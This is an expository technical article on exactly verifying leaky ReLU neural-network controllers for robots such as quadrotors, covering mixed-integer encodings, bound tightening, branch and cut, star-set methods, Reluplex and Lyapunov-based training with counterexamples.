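# Exact verification of leaky ReLU controllers for safety-critical robots

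## The robot, the controller and the property to be proved

A neural-network controller is a trained function that takes a robot's state as input and returns commands for its motors. Verifying such a controller means proving by computation that it has a stated property at every state in a region, including states nobody has tested. Exact verification uses the network's own function in the proof, while relaxed verification uses a simpler, larger set that encloses that function. Exact verification is possible for a network of leaky ReLU units because the network is piecewise linear. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, chose these units because they are widely used, and note that the choice lets them verify stability exactly, "without relaxation for safety-critical robot missions". Other researchers relax the network and divide the region into pieces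 small enough that the relaxation error no longer prevents a proof. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), who take this approach in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, argue that exact solvers typically scale poorly.

A mission is safety-critical when failure can be catastrophic. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, gives the examples of autonomous vehicles, passenger aircraft, surgical robots, and robots that explore oceans or other planets, where an expensive experiment happens only once. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, sort the properties that one might want to prove about a robot by how expressive they are. The most expressive are rules about behaviour over unlimited time, for example that an office robot keeps returning to two rooms forever and never enters the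 conference room while people are using it. Proofs of such rules usually need a discrete model of the world, which Manganaris and colleagues consider unrealistic in most cases. Reach-avoid properties are less expressive, and require the robot to reach region A eventually and never enter region B. The least expressive properties are that the robot stays inside a safe set, or that it eventually settles at a goal. Most work on exact verification of robot controllers concerns these last two properties, which are already hard to prove.

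### A quadrotor and its model

One example is a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, that must hover at a fixed point. Its *state* is the list of numbers that, together with the commands it receives, determines what it does next. A simplified quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane has six of these numbers: horizontal position, height, tilt, and the rate at which each changes. The full three-dimensional craft has twelve. The *control input* is the thrust of the rotors, which has upper and lower limits.

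A *plant model* is a mathematical description of how the state changes under a control input. In discrete time it is a function f that takes the present state x and input u and returns the state one short step later:

x′ = f(x, u)

The controller is a function π that maps the state to the input, u = π(x). Substituting it into the model gives the *closed loop*, x′ = f(x, π(x)), or g(x) for short. Stability and safety are properties of g, since whether a thrust command is safe depends on where it takes the craft under the model. Feedback also makes the closed loop harder to analyze than the network alone. As Everett points out, the network's output affects its next input, so any looseness in an estimate of the output compounds over time.

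The obvious way to check a closed loop is to run it, as Dai and colleagues did with their planar quadrotor from 10,000 starting states drawn uniformly from a box. The neural-network controller brought the quadrotor to a hover from 9,996 of them. A standard linear controller, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), succeeded from 8,078, and the network also succeeded from all of these.

That is a good test result, but it leaves nearly all of the box unexamined. In six dimensions, 10,000 points are equivalent to a grid with fewer than five points along each axis, and in twelve dimensions to one with barely more than two. A grid with ten points per axis would take a million simulations for the planar craft and a trillion for the full one, and would still leave gaps between the points. If all 10,000 runs had succeeded, one could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of the states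 in the box lead to failure. But one could not say where those states are, and gusts of wind do not push the craft into all states equally often. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that a network can do well on a large sample of inputs and still go wrong on new ones. A deliberate search finds failures better than random sampling does, but as Manganaris and colleagues note, it too gives no guarantee when it finds none. They add that it needs fewer assumptions about the robot and the controller than a proof does.

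### The leaky ReLU controller

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum y of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed *activation function*. The *leaky ReLU* is the activation

max(y, cy), with 0 < c < 1.

A leaky ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant c. With c = 0 it becomes the ordinary ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. The graph of a leaky ReLU is two straight lines that meet at the origin, and this makes exact verification possible.

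A toy controller with two neurons shows how. Suppose that it handles only the quadrotor's vertical motion, with h for the height above the hover point and v for the upward speed, and that c = 0.1. The neurons receive y₁ = h + 2v and y₂ = h + v. Write w₁ and w₂ for what comes out of them, and let the correction to the hovering thrust be u = −2w₁ + w₂. Each neuron is on one of its two straight pieces, which makes four combinations:

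| Sign of y₁ | Sign of y₂ | Thrust correction u |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | −h − 3v |
| positive | negative | −1.9h − 3.9v |
| negative | positive | 0.8h + 0.6v |
| negative | negative | −0.1h − 0.3v |

The lines h + 2v = 0 and h + v = 0 divide the plane of states into four wedges. The controller is linear inside each wedge, and the formulas for neighboring wedges agree on their shared boundary, so the thrust never jumps. Such a function is called *piecewise linear*, although strictly the pieces of a general network are linear plus a constant. A network with more layers is also piecewise linear, because a linear function of a linear function is linear.

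Adding neurons multiplies the pieces. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, more than a billion for n = 30, although many of them occur at no state. The list is finite, so a solver can search it by giving each neuron a variable that is either 0 or 1. A network of smooth units such as tanh has no such finite list to search.

### Queries and answers

A *verification query* has the form "for every state in this box, this inequality holds". A box is a lower and an upper limit for each number in the state. Li and colleagues write the query as F(x) > 0 for all x in the box B. The function F may contain the controller, the plant model and anything else that the property involves. A verifier can return proved, refuted (with a *counterexample*, a state in the box where the inequality fails) or unknown.

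The toy controller illustrates all three. Suppose the box contains the states with h and v between −1 and 1. The property that u is greater than −3 throughout the box is false, and the state h = v = 1, where the correction is −4, is a counterexample. The property that u is greater than −5 is true. A linear function on a polygon takes its smallest value at a corner, so it is enough to compute u at the corners of the four pieces, and the minimum of −4 proves the property.

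Interval arithmetic, the relaxation that takes the least computation, keeps only the range of each quantity and discards how the quantities depend on one another. Here y₁ lies between −3 and 3 and y₂ between −2 and 2, so w₁ lies between −0.3 and 3 and w₂ between −0.2 and 2. Hence u lies between −6.2 and 2.6. These bounds are valid, but the actual range is −4 to 0.5. The bound of −6.2 would require w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −0.2 at the same state, but w₁ reaches 3 only at h = v = 1, where w₂ is 2. Interval arithmetic therefore has to return "unknown" for the property u > −5, although it could prove u > −7 with almost no computation.

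The main terms can now be defined by the answers:

- A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved.
- It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one.
- A *relaxation* replaces the network's exact input-output relation by a larger, simpler set that contains it. A verifier that stops there can be sound but not complete.
- *Exact verification* represents the network's function itself, and is both sound and complete for the stated model.

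Usage varies a little. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier sound only if its counterexamples are also genuine. "Complete" and "exact" also differ in meaning. Li and colleagues call a single pass of relaxed bounds an incomplete verifier, and the same pass with repeated splitting of the box a complete one. In practice, the complete verifier runs under a time limit and may still return "unknown", and exact solvers run out of time too.

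Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once at the state in question, but a proof covers infinitely many states and cannot be checked this way. The rules of the annual competition for neural-network verifiers reflect this difference. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. The organisers generally do not know the right answer themselves, so a false proof that no rival tool contradicts could pass unnoticed.

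### Proving that the quadrotor settles

"The quadrotor ends up hovering" is a claim about whole flights, and a query is about single states. The link between them is more than a century old. A *Lyapunov function* V assigns to each state a number that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. It behaves like energy in a system with friction. The usual form of the last requirement is

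V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some fixed κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.1, fifty such steps reduce V to about half a per cent of its starting value. The condition involves only one step, so a verifier doesn't have to analyse long trajectories, as *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) points out. It fits the query format directly, since it requires (1 − κ)V(x) − V(g(x)) to be at least zero for every x in the box.

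The prize is a *region of attraction*, a set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the goal. It is tempting to think that a box in which V always falls must be one. It need not be. The box in which Dai and colleagues verified their planar quadrotor allows heights up to 0.75 m from the hover point and vertical speeds up to 4 m/s. A craft that is 0.7 m too high and climbing at 4 m/s is out of that box in little more than a hundredth of a second, whatever a realistic controller does. V may have been falling all the while, since the craft was losing speed. Outside the box, however, nobody has proved anything, and V is free to rise again. (So the four failed simulations would contradict no proof even if they had started inside the verified box. The sampled box was in fact somewhat larger.)

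The solution is to define the boundary with V itself. A *sublevel set* of V contains the states at which V is at most some number ρ. Suppose that this whole set lies inside the verified box and that the quadrotor starts in it. After one step V is smaller, so the new state is still in the sublevel set and therefore in the box, where the condition applies again. The sublevel set is thus *invariant*, meaning that the closed loop never leaves it, which was not true of the box. V shrinks towards zero, a value it takes only at the goal.

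Dai and colleagues set ρ to the smallest value of V on the surface of the box. A continuous path cannot leave the box without crossing that surface, but a discrete-time step can jump over it, and V might also be below ρ somewhere outside. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), three of whom also worked on the 2021 paper, object that the resulting set is not guaranteed to be invariant. They add a requirement to the query, so that from every state in the box with V below ρ, V must fall and the next state must also lie in the box.

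The repaired version can also certify a larger region. In their example, a point in the plane moves a tenth of the way to the goal at every step, V is the squared distance to the goal, and the box runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. No step leaves the box, so the whole box is a region of attraction. The older method certifies only the largest circle that fits inside the box, which covers about 79% of its area.

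A quadrotor that converges to its hover point might still hit something on the way. To rule this out, one uses a *barrier function*, a function of the state whose sign separates the unsafe states from a set that the robot never leaves. To prove that the quadrotor stays below a ceiling, one shows that no step of the closed loop changes the sign from safe to unsafe. This does not show whether the quadrotor ever reaches the hover point.

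## How a leaky ReLU network is encoded exactly

A *mixed-integer program* (MIP) is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Good general-purpose solvers exist for MIPs with a linear objective and linear constraints, so the most direct way to verify a leaky ReLU controller exactly is to write it in that form. Each neuron that may be on either of its two linear pieces needs four linear inequalities and one variable β that equals 0 or 1.

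### One neuron

Let y be the input of a neuron and w = max(y, cy) its output. Suppose that y lies between l and u for every state in the box, with l negative and u positive. The numbers l and u are the neuron's *pre-activation bounds*, and a neuron whose bounds have opposite signs is *unstable*. (This has nothing to do with the stability of the robot. Since u is now a bound, T will stand for the thrust correction of the toy controller.)

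The output is the larger of y and cy, so it is at least as large as each of them:

w ≥ y and w ≥ cy.

These inequalities stop w from being too small. To stop it from being too large, one would like to add w ≤ y for positive inputs and w ≤ cy for negative ones, but each of these ceilings is wrong on the other side of zero. The remedy is to raise a ceiling by just enough wherever it should not apply. For positive y, the true output exceeds cy by (1 − c)y, which is at most (1 − c)u. For negative y, the true output exceeds y by −(1 − c)y, which is at most −(1 − c)l. Hence

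w ≤ cy + (1 − c)uβ and w ≤ y − (1 − c)l(1 − β), with β either 0 or 1.

Dai and colleagues encode their neurons this way. The technique is called *big-M*, after the large constant M that raises an upper bound so high that it has no effect.

If β = 1, the ceiling on the right becomes w ≤ y, which with w ≥ y gives w = y. The inequality w ≥ cy then becomes y ≥ cy, which rules out negative inputs. If β = 0, the ceiling on the left becomes w ≤ cy, so w = cy, and w ≥ y rules out positive inputs. In each case, the other ceiling only repeats that y is within its bounds. The solver can therefore choose β freely only at y = 0, where both values give w = 0.

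For c = 0.1, l = −1 and u = 1, the ceilings are w ≤ 0.1y + 0.9β and w ≤ y + 0.9(1 − β). Two inputs show how they work:

| Input y | β | w is at least | w is at most | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | impossible |
| −0.5 | 1 | −0.05 | −0.5 | impossible |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

### The network and the closed loop

Connecting neurons requires no new kind of constraint, because the weighted sums between layers are already linear equations. The outputs w of one layer enter the equations for the inputs y of the next. The toy controller becomes y₁ = h + 2v, y₂ = h + v and T = −2w₁ + w₂, with four inequalities and one binary variable for each neuron. Each of the four settings of β₁ and β₂ corresponds to one row of the controller's table of linear pieces. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019)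 points out that such a formulation always has the same output as the network for the same input, and that its size grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

A stability query compares V at the present state with V one step later, so it must encode the plant and the Lyapunov function as well as the controller, all in piecewise linear form. A quadrotor's equations of motion contain sines and cosines of the tilt, so Dai and colleagues train a leaky ReLU network to approximate them and use it as the plant model f. Their Lyapunov function is also a leaky ReLU network with one extra term. For the planar quadrotor, the plant network has 14 hidden neurons, the controller 10 and the Lyapunov network 24. The query contains 72 neurons because it includes the Lyapunov network twice, once for each state. The solver maximises V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x) over the box. A maximum of zero, which occurs at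 the goal, proves that V falls as required. If the maximum is positive, the solver also returns the state where the condition is violated most.

The encoding has to cover two further functions. One is the *clamp*, which cuts the controller's output off at the limits of the rotors. For limits a and b, it can be built from two ordinary ReLU units:

clamp(z) = b − ReLU(b − a − ReLU(z − a)).

Suppose the toy controller's correction must stay between −3 and 3. At h = v = 1, the network's raw output is −4. The inner ReLU turns −4 + 3 = −1 into 0, the outer ReLU leaves 6 unchanged, and the result is 3 − 6 = −3, the lower limit. These two ReLUs add at most two binary variables per rotor. Shaham and Padır (2024), in *Learning a Stable, Safe, Distributed Feedback Controller for a Heterogeneous Platoon*, use the same construction to keep the acceleration of small self-driving cars within 3 m/s².

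The other function is the *1-norm*, the sum of the absolute values of a list of numbers. It is the extra term in the Lyapunov function of Dai and colleagues, who add it because a piecewise-linear network that equals zero at the goal is most likely a single linear function nearby. Such a function is negative on one side of the goal, where V has to be positive. An absolute value is max(y, −y), which is the formula for a leaky ReLU with c = −1. Putting c = −1 into the four inequalities gives

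w ≥ y, w ≥ −y, w ≤ −y + 2uβ and w ≤ y − 2l(1 − β),

and this is indeed their encoding of the norm, up to the order of the terms. For the planar quadrotor, clamp and norm together add up to 16 binary variables to the 72.

### Finding the bounds

Any valid l and u make the encoding exact, however loose they are. Loose bounds slow the solver down all the same, because it begins by letting each β take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the MIP into a *linear program* (LP), which has only continuous variables and is much easier to solve. How closely the LP follows the network depends heavily on the bounds, as *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (2020) explains. When y = 0, a leaky ReLU returns 0, but a fractional β allows w to be as large as

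(1 − c) · u · |l| / (u − l).

With c = 0.1 this is 0.45 for bounds of −1 and 1, and 4.5 for bounds of −10 and 10.

The calculation of bounds starts from the box of states and proceeds layer by layer. Interval arithmetic is the easiest method. *EnerGNN* (2026) gives the rule that the smallest possible weighted sum comes from multiplying each positive weight by the lower bound of its input and each negative weight by the upper bound, while the largest comes from doing the reverse. A leaky ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to l and u gives bounds on w.

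An LP also accounts for the fact that all neurons depend on the same state. *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (2024) describes a procedure that keeps only the part of the network that feeds a given neuron, relaxes the binary variables, and minimises and maximises the neuron's value over what is left. Each neuron requires two LPs, so the 72 neurons of the planar quadrotor's query would require 144. That is manageable, but *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes that the computation scales badly for deep and large networks. If the binary variables stay integers, each problem is a MIP and gives the exact range, but takes more computation.

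Applied to the toy controller's thrust correction, with h and v between −1 and 1, the methods give:

| Method | Lower bound on T | Upper bound on T |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −6.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear program | −4 | 1.175 |
| Small MIP | −4 | 0.5 |

Suppose the network had another layer, in which a neuron receives T − 1.5. Interval arithmetic gives this input an upper bound of 1.1, which leaves the neuron unstable, but the LP lowers the bound to −0.325. The neuron is therefore always on its negative piece, and the single equation w = cy describes it. Likewise, w = y describes a neuron whose lower bound is zero or more. These *stable* neurons need no inequalities or binary variables. A relaxation is also exact for them, because the linear bounds on such a neuron coincide with the function itself (*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, 2026).

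If the neuron had received T − 1 instead, the LP would have left its upper bound at 0.175, and only the small MIP would have shown that the neuron is stable. Someone therefore has to decide how much time to spend on bounds before solving the main problem. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), observe that once a bound on a piecewise-linear unit passes a certain threshold, tightening it further does not improve the encoding. For example, once the upper bound of a ReLU is below zero, the encoding is the same whether the bound is −0.3 or −3. Their procedure first computes coarse bounds for all neurons, then spends more time only on those for which a tighter bound could still help.

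### Branch and cut

*Branch and bound* means splitting a problem into cases and discarding each case that its bound already settles. MIP solvers use a version called *branch and cut*, which also adds inequalities during the search. The toy controller is small enough that we can follow the branching by hand for the property that T never exceeds 1 in the box.

1. The solver relaxes β₁ and β₂ to the interval from 0 to 1 and maximises T. The LP gives 1.175, at the state h = 1, v = −0.5, with β₂ = 0.625. Since 1.175 is more than 1, this proves nothing yet.
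2. Running the actual network at that state gives T = 0.5. The true maximum is therefore somewhere between 0.5 and 1.175.
3. The solver branches on the fractional variable β₂. With β₂ = 1, which restricts the states to h + v ≥ 0, a new LP gives a maximum of 0.5. With β₂ = 0 the maximum is 0.4.
4. Both values are below 1, so the property holds. The exact maximum is 0.5, because the network attains this value and no branch allows more.

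The solver never had to branch on β₁. A larger w₁ makes T smaller, so maximising T pushes w₁ down to max(y₁, cy₁), where the relaxation is exact. Proving that T stays above −5 requires no branching, since the first LP gives a lower bound of −4. Loosening the bounds on y₂ from ±2 to ±20 would keep the encoding correct, but the first LP in the maximisation would return 9.275 instead of 1.175.

As this example shows, "without relaxation" describes the final answer, not the steps that lead to it. The solver solves a relaxed problem at every node of its search tree, but it keeps branching until the bounds are conclusive. Once every β is 0 or 1, nothing relaxed remains. Dai and colleagues point out that each node may also yield a counterexample, and they use the whole list of counterexamples to retrain the controller.

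A *cut* is an inequality that the true function always satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, show why cuts are useful with a ReLU neuron whose input is y = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, where x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 the input is −0.5 and the output 0, yet the relaxed encoding with β = 0.5 allows w = 0.25. Consider the additional inequality

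w ≤ x₂ − 0.5β.

This inequality is valid for β = 0, where w = 0, and for β = 1, where it reduces to x₁ ≤ 1. But at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 it forces w = 0. One neuron has exponentially many inequalities of this kind, so the solver adds only those that its current LP solution violates. This reduced a leading solver's running time by a factor of 7 on smaller verification problems. Anderson and colleagues also derive the corresponding inequalities for the leaky ReLU and show that a solver can search for a violated one in time proportional to the neuron's number of inputs.

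Other encodings represent the same function and differ only in how long the solver takes. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) reports that the weak relaxation of big-M may force a solver to explore a huge number of nodes, while the tightest known formulation is too large to work with easily. Partition-based formulations are a compromise between the two and often speed up the solver significantly.

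### Splitting sets of states

Another approach is to push the whole set of states through the network without using a MIP. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám do this with *star sets* in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) and in an extended journal version, *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (2025). A star set consists of a centre, a list of direction vectors, and linear inequalities that limit how far one may go along each vector. A box is a simple example. A layer's weighted sums transform the centre and the vectors but not the inequalities.

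At an unstable leaky ReLU neuron, the algorithm cuts the star in two along y = 0. It leaves the half with positive y unchanged and multiplies the neuron's coordinate by c in the other. At a stable neuron, one half is empty, so the algorithm continues with a single star. In the toy controller, the first neuron cuts the square of states along h + 2v = 0 and the second along h + v = 0, which produces the four wedges in its table. The union of the final stars is exactly the set of values the network can output, so checking a property means testing whether any star intersects the forbidden region. Cutting does not need the finite bounds l and u that the big-M encoding requires, so it also works when the set of states is unbounded.

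Antal and colleagues say they handle the leaky ReLU on bounded sets the same way as an existing tool, NNV. They add the full formal description and the extension to unbounded sets. None of their benchmark networks contains leaky ReLU units, so their measurements apply to leaky ReLU controllers only by analogy.

One of the benchmarks is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Detailed results are listed for 13 networks on one property, that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead. In principle 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ stars, but the exact analysis ended with between 542 and 13,143. It proved the property for 12 networks and refuted it for the other. A relaxed version of the algorithm, which replaces each cut with an enclosing triangle and so always keeps a single star,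 proved the property for seven. Averaged over all the networks tested on this property, the exact analysis took 98 seconds on eight threads and the relaxed one took 11 seconds on one thread. For the hardest properties, the exact analysis took about ten hours or more on average.

The difference is greater on a drone-hovering benchmark of eight networks with two properties each. The exact analysis proved nine of the 16 cases, refuted three, and had not finished the other four after 48 hours. The relaxed analysis finished every case within 90 seconds and proved none. The exact analysis also found a fault in a small thermostat controller that was supposed to switch the heater off between 22 and 23 °C. In 32 milliseconds, it established that the controller does not always do so and produced a temperature at which it fails. The relaxed analysis could not distinguish a real failure from its own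 approximation error.

### Repairing first and splitting later

The *Reluplex* algorithm (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) delays splitting for as long as possible. It is a *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver, which decides whether any assignment of values satisfies a logical formula. To verify a property, one uses the solver to search for a counterexample.

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex starts from values that may violate some of the constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex extends this to neurons by treating y and w as separate variables that may temporarily violate w = max(0, y). Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two hidden neurons whose output equals its input for inputs between 0 and 1, and check whether the output can be 0.5 or more. The algorithm sets the output to 0.5, which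 requires one of the neurons to output 0.5 although its input is still 0. The algorithm then raises that neuron's input to 0.5. This requires the network's input to be 0.5 as well, which makes the other neuron's input −0.5, consistent with its output of 0. All the constraints now hold, so the algorithm has found a solution without splitting on either neuron.

If repairs to the same neuron keep failing, Reluplex splits on the neuron's sign. Katz and colleagues found by experiment that five repairs is a good threshold. The algorithm also tightens bounds as it runs, and they often saw that after splits on about 10% of the neurons, the new bounds determined the signs of all the others. In their comparison on two ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex solved all eight queries, while the MIP solver Gurobi quickly solved the three that required no splitting and timed out on the five that did. Reluplex handles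 only the plain ReLU, but extending it to a leaky ReLU looks straightforward, since one would only have to replace the rule for a broken pair with w = max(y, cy).

### What the negative slope changes

A leaky ReLU needs the same number of binary variables as a plain one, one for each unstable neuron. In a plain ReLU (c = 0), an inactive neuron outputs zero, so it drops out of all later equations. When c is positive, an inactive neuron outputs cy, so later layers still depend on its input y. In a star-set representation, the plain ReLU sets the negative half of the star to zero along that neuron's dimension, while the leaky ReLU shrinks it by a factor of c.

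Because w can now be as low as cl instead of 0, fewer terms vanish and interval bounds on later neurons can be wider, which makes the problem harder for the solver. It helps the solver that the excess a fractional β allows at y = 0 is multiplied by 1 − c, which makes it 10% smaller for c = 0.1. Neither effect is large for small c.

The leaky ReLU is also invertible, since y is the smaller of w and w/c. The plain ReLU maps all negative inputs to zero, which matters for control. If the quadrotor is one metre too low and sinking at 1 m/s, both neurons of the toy controller are inactive, and its thrust correction is 0.4. With c = 0, the correction would be zero, and the controller would not counteract the descent. The plain ReLU can also hinder training, because a neuron that is inactive for every input stops learning. Shaham and Padır, who use c = 0.1, found that leaky ReLU networks generally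 converged more easily than plain ReLU networks in their training algorithm.

None of these exact methods works for a smooth unit such as tanh, which has no finite list of linear pieces. If many short segments replace its curved graph, the solver's answer is exact for the segments but not for the network. Another option is to enclose the curve between straight lines, which is a relaxation. Antal and colleagues add that computing exactly which outputs a tanh or sigmoid network can produce is in most cases undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance of the problem.

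## The case for exactness in proving stability

Dai and colleagues justify exact verification only by saying that robot missions are safety-critical, but their method gives further reasons for it. The method alternates between training and verification. A solver checks the current controller, and the states where the check fails guide the next round of training. Because the solver is exact, the loop ends only with a proof of stability, and every counterexample is a real violation, so the controller is never retrained to fix a problem it doesn't have. A solver that maximises the violation also finds the worst one, which training can then reduce directly.

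No earlier work was known to have trained a neural-network controller together with a neural-network Lyapunov function that proves its stability. Earlier methods that proved stability were limited to linear or polynomial controllers.

### Three networks and two queries

The plant model, the controller and the Lyapunov function each contain a leaky ReLU network. Let x\* be the goal state and u\* the input that holds the robot there, which for a quadrotor is the thrust that balances its weight. A freshly trained network N will not give exactly the right value at the goal, so Dai and colleagues shift each one by a constant:

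- plant model: f(x, u) = N₁(x, u) − N₁(x\*, u\*) + x\*
- controller: π(x) = clamp(N₂(x) − N₂(x\*) + u\*)
- Lyapunov function: V(x) = N₃(x) − N₃(x\*) + ‖R(x − x\*)‖₁

At x = x\*, the network terms cancel, so the controller returns u\*, the model stays at x\*, and V is zero. This is true for any weights, so training cannot change it and the solver does not have to check it.

The last term of V keeps V positive near the goal. It is the 1-norm of R times the displacement from the goal, where R is a matrix trained along with the networks. This norm is positive away from the goal only if R maps every nonzero displacement to a nonzero vector. To guarantee this, the method builds R from fixed rotations and a diagonal matrix whose entries are a fixed positive number plus rᵢ². Training changes only the rᵢ, so the entries stay positive.

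Even so, the network part could pull V below zero, either further from the goal or close to it if R is too small. The first query therefore tests whether V is positive. MIP solvers handle "at least" but not "more than", so the query asks for slightly more than positivity, V(x) ≥ ε‖R(x − x\*)‖₁ for some fixed ε between 0 and 1. The solver computes

max over the box of ε‖R(x − x\*)‖₁ − V(x).

Inserting the formula for V into the condition shows that the network part may be negative, but its size may not exceed (1 − ε) times the norm. The stricter condition rules out nothing in principle. Dai and colleagues prove that any piecewise-linear V that is positive away from the goal satisfies it once multiplied by a large enough constant, and this scaling does not affect whether V falls.

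The second query is the one on the decrease of V, for which the solver computes

max over the box of V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x).

Both expressions are zero at the goal, so neither maximum can be negative. If both are zero, V is positive and falls as required throughout the box. The networks were small:

| Robot | Numbers in the state | Plant network | Controller | Lyapunov network | Neurons in the second query |
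|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 8, 4, 4 | 46 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 7, 7 | 6, 4 | 10, 10, 4 | 72 |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 10, 10 | 16, 8 | 16, 12, 8 | 116 |

The middle columns list the neurons in each hidden layer. The last column counts the Lyapunov network twice and leaves out the clamp and the norm. The first query contains the Lyapunov network once and neither of the others, so it has 24 neurons for the planar quadrotor.

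A maximum of zero proves the controller stable, but a positive maximum shows only that this V fails to decrease, or to be positive, at some state. The robot might not fail from that state, because a different V might prove the same controller stable.

### False alarms at the goal

The second query has no margin at the goal, and this is where exactness matters most. Take a craft with a single state x, its height above the goal, between −1 and 1. Its controller has one leaky ReLU neuron with c = 0.1 and a trainable gain k, so that

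x′ = x − k · max(x, 0.1x).

Let V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.1, so every step must reduce the distance to the goal by at least 10%. With k = 1.5, a step from above the goal multiplies x by −0.5, and a step from below multiplies it by 0.85. The condition holds everywhere, and the exact maximum of V(x′) − 0.9V(x) is zero, at x = 0.

Interval arithmetic puts x′ between −2.5 and 1.15, so its bound on the violation is 2.5. Splitting the box soon makes the bound negative in small boxes away from the goal. But in a box from −d to d around the goal the bound is 2.5d, and in a box from 0 to d it is 1.5d. These bounds shrink with the box but never reach zero, so some box at the goal always remains unproved. Tighter relaxations can avoid this if the splits are in the right place. For this reason, Yang and colleagues changed their verifier's splitting rule to favour cuts through the goal. A MIP solver needs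 no such rule because its linear program contains the true function once the solver has fixed the binary variables.

The solver also works with finite precision, and Dai and colleagues accept a proof when the maxima are around 10⁻⁶. If V(x′) exceeds (1 − κ)V(x) by at most 10⁻⁶, then V still falls wherever κV(x) is larger than 10⁻⁶, which for κ = 0.1 means wherever V(x) is above 10⁻⁵. The computation therefore proves that the modelled robot enters a tiny region around the goal and stays there, not that it converges to the goal itself. This guarantee is weaker than the theorem's, but the difference hardly matters for a hovering quadrotor.

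### Learning from counterexamples

The first of the two training loops collects counterexamples:

1. The solver computes both maxima. If both are zero, training is finished.
2. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the counterexamples to two training sets, one for each query. These include the worst state and any others that the solver came across in its search tree.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the controller, the Lyapunov network and R together to reduce the violations at the stored states. It stops when no stored state violates a condition or when it reaches a limit on the number of passes.
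4. The solver checks the new networks.

This is a standard scheme in program synthesis. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) uses it to train a Lyapunov network for a system with two states, and in one example the scheme succeeds in the third round, after two counterexamples.

In the one-state example, if training starts at k = 0.5, a step from below the goal multiplies x by 0.95, which doesn't shrink it enough. The worst state is x = −1, with a violation of 0.05. Once this state is in the training set, any k from 1 to 19 meets the condition there, including k = 2.5, at which a craft that starts 1 m too high overshoots to 1.5 m too low. If training ended up at k = 2.5, the next call to the solver would return x = 1, with a violation of 0.6. The two states together allow only k from 1 to 1.9, which are exactly the values for which the condition holds everywhere. Two states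 are therefore enough for this problem, but a problem with twelve numbers in the state may need a huge number.

The second loop does without a training set and reduces the worst violation directly. It minimises the sum of the two maxima over the weights, taking one gradient step after each pair of solver calls. The difficulty is that a maximum found by a MIP solver has no obvious derivative. Dai and colleagues obtain one by fixing every binary variable at its optimal value and keeping only the linear constraints that hold with equality. The continuous variables s then satisfy a system of linear equations As = b, and the maximum is

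cᵀA⁻¹b + d,

where A, b, c and d depend on the weights in a known way (c is here a list of coefficients, not the slope of the leaky ReLU). Standard software can differentiate this expression.

In the one-state example with k = 0.5, the worst violation occurs at the edge of the box, x = −1, where the neuron is on its negative piece. With the state and the piece held fixed, the violation is 0.1 − 0.1k, so its derivative with respect to k is −0.1. A gradient step of size 10 raises k from 0.5 to 1.5, and the solver then returns zero for this query. The derivative is valid only if a tiny change in the weights leaves the binary variables and the binding constraints unchanged. If two different states tie for the worst violation, there may be no single derivative.

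Exact counterexamples matter to the guarantee behind a related method. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) keeps the plant and a ReLU controller fixed and searches only for a Lyapunov function of the form V(x) = xᵀPx. For any given state, the change in V over one step is linear in the entries of P, so each counterexample excludes a half-space of matrices, including the one just tried. Because the algorithm always proposes a matrix at the centre of those that remain, it is guaranteed to find a valid one after finitely many rounds, provided the valid matrices form a set with some volume. A false counterexample could break this guarantee, because it might exclude valid matrices.

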